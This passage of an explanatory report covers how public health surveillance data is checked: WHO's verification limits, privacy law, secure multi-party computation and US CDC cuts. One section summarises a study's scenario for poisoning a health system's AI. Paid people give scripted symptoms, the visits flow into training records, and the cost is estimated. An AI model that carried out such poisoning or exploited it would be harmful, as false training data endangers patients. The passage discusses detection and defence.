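This can expose either a false rumour or a concealed outbreak, but it depends heavily on the government's honesty. In September 2019, WHO heard unofficially that a person with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. The government reported that the country had no Ebola. WHO wrote in a public notice on 21 September that it had not received clinical details or test results, so it had no way to check the denial. Nobody confirmed Ebola, so the case doesn't prove a cover-up.

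The International Health Regulations set no penalty for a government that refuses to cooperate. WHO can share its information with other countries if the risk is serious enough, which puts some pressure on the government. Imported cases are often better evidence, because doctors in another country have tested the patients themselves.

Verification is also designed to confirm events, not to check routine statistics. If asked in 2021 to confirm that COVID-19 was spreading, Russia could truthfully have said yes, and that answer would not have addressed its suspiciously smooth death counts.

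### Does privacy law protect attackers?

Some false records can be detected only by someone who can compare many patients. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that writes up each consultation puts what they say into their medical records, and a health system later trains its AI on those records. The attack would cost between $20,000 and $200,000 and would not require a break-in.

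Each visit would look genuine, so the hospitals would have to search for patterns across patients. Abtahi and colleagues argue that two privacy laws, HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the EU, discourage such searches because hospitals fear breaking the rules. The problem is worse when the visits are spread across several institutions. A hospital may also need evidence of an attack to justify a search, but have no way to get that evidence without searching.

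The scenario has no known precedent. Abtahi and colleagues concede that both laws contain provisions that could allow these checks, and they describe the difficulties as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. One provision they cite, Article 9(2)(i) of the GDPR, concerns public health, so it may help a disease control agency more than a hospital.

Many surveillance checks don't need patient records. For example, an analyst can compare a county's weekly case counts with its wastewater data without knowing anyone's name. But duplicate records and invented patients are harder to find without personal details like the ones researchers used to clean England's contact tracing database.

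Privacy-preserving methods allow some checks between organisations. Suppose three hospitals have 4, 7 and 9 cases, and the health department reports a total of 14. The hospitals suspect an error but don't want to reveal their own counts. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| Hospital's true count | Number for hospital A | Number for hospital B | Number for hospital C |
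|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 | 10 | −3 | −3 |
| B: 7 | 2 | 9 | −4 |
| C: 9 | −5 | 6 | 8 |
| Sum | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Each hospital announces only the sum of its column. The three sums add up to 20, so six cases are missing from the official total. This method is a simple form of secure multi-party computation, which the NSA guidance recommends. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

The method finds cases lost after the hospitals counted them, but not a false count from one hospital. Differential privacy adds random noise to protect individuals, and if the noise typically changes a total by five cases, a check cannot reliably detect two invented patients. The NSA guidance warns that privacy-preserving methods can also require a lot of computation.

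Federated learning can make the conflict worse. The guidance lists it as a way to protect privacy, while Abtahi and colleagues warn that it makes the source of poisoned data harder to trace. Both are right, because keeping hospitals' records private also hides them from investigators.

The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases in AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An audit for such biases might reveal poisoning that makes a model underestimate disease in one group, but it wouldn't establish whether the bias was deliberate.

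The European Health Data Space, a planned network for sharing health data among the EU's 27 countries, could impose stricter requirements. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules for the network. Abtahi and colleagues want those rules to require tests against attacks, security certification for suppliers and robust aggregation.

### Fewer sources to check against

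In the United States, permission to compare data with another source is of little use if that source is no longer available. Scientific American's *Trump’s Health Cuts Leave States with Gaping Holes in Disease Surveillance* reports that CDC lost nearly 2,000 jobs in 2025 and that its staff lost access to their counterparts at WHO, from which the United States was withdrawing. The White House proposed cutting CDC's budget by more than half for 2026, though Congress had favoured smaller cuts.

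State officials had used information from both organisations to prepare for diseases arriving from abroad. Massachusetts turned to BEACON, a Boston University system that uses AI to scan local news in many languages. Illinois used BlueDot, a company whose AI reads officials' comments and livestock health reports, along with a weekly outbreak summary from Brown University. Washington State had set up its own office for global surveillance, but the loss of federal money affected that office too.

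These systems can find outbreaks that official channels miss, and BEACON has experts who assess the signals. But Nahid Bhadelia, who directs the university centre where BEACON is based, acknowledges that the systems don't replace WHO's contacts in 194 member countries. They also rely partly on public text, which an attacker can plant more easily than a laboratory result. If BEACON and BlueDot both pick up the same false story, a state official may count it as two independent reports.

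The removal of federal datasets creates a similar problem within the country. An analyst who doubts a state's figures may no longer have a federal series to compare them with. Scientific American's article doesn't identify any false figure that went unnoticed because of the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find without the federal data that might have revealed it.
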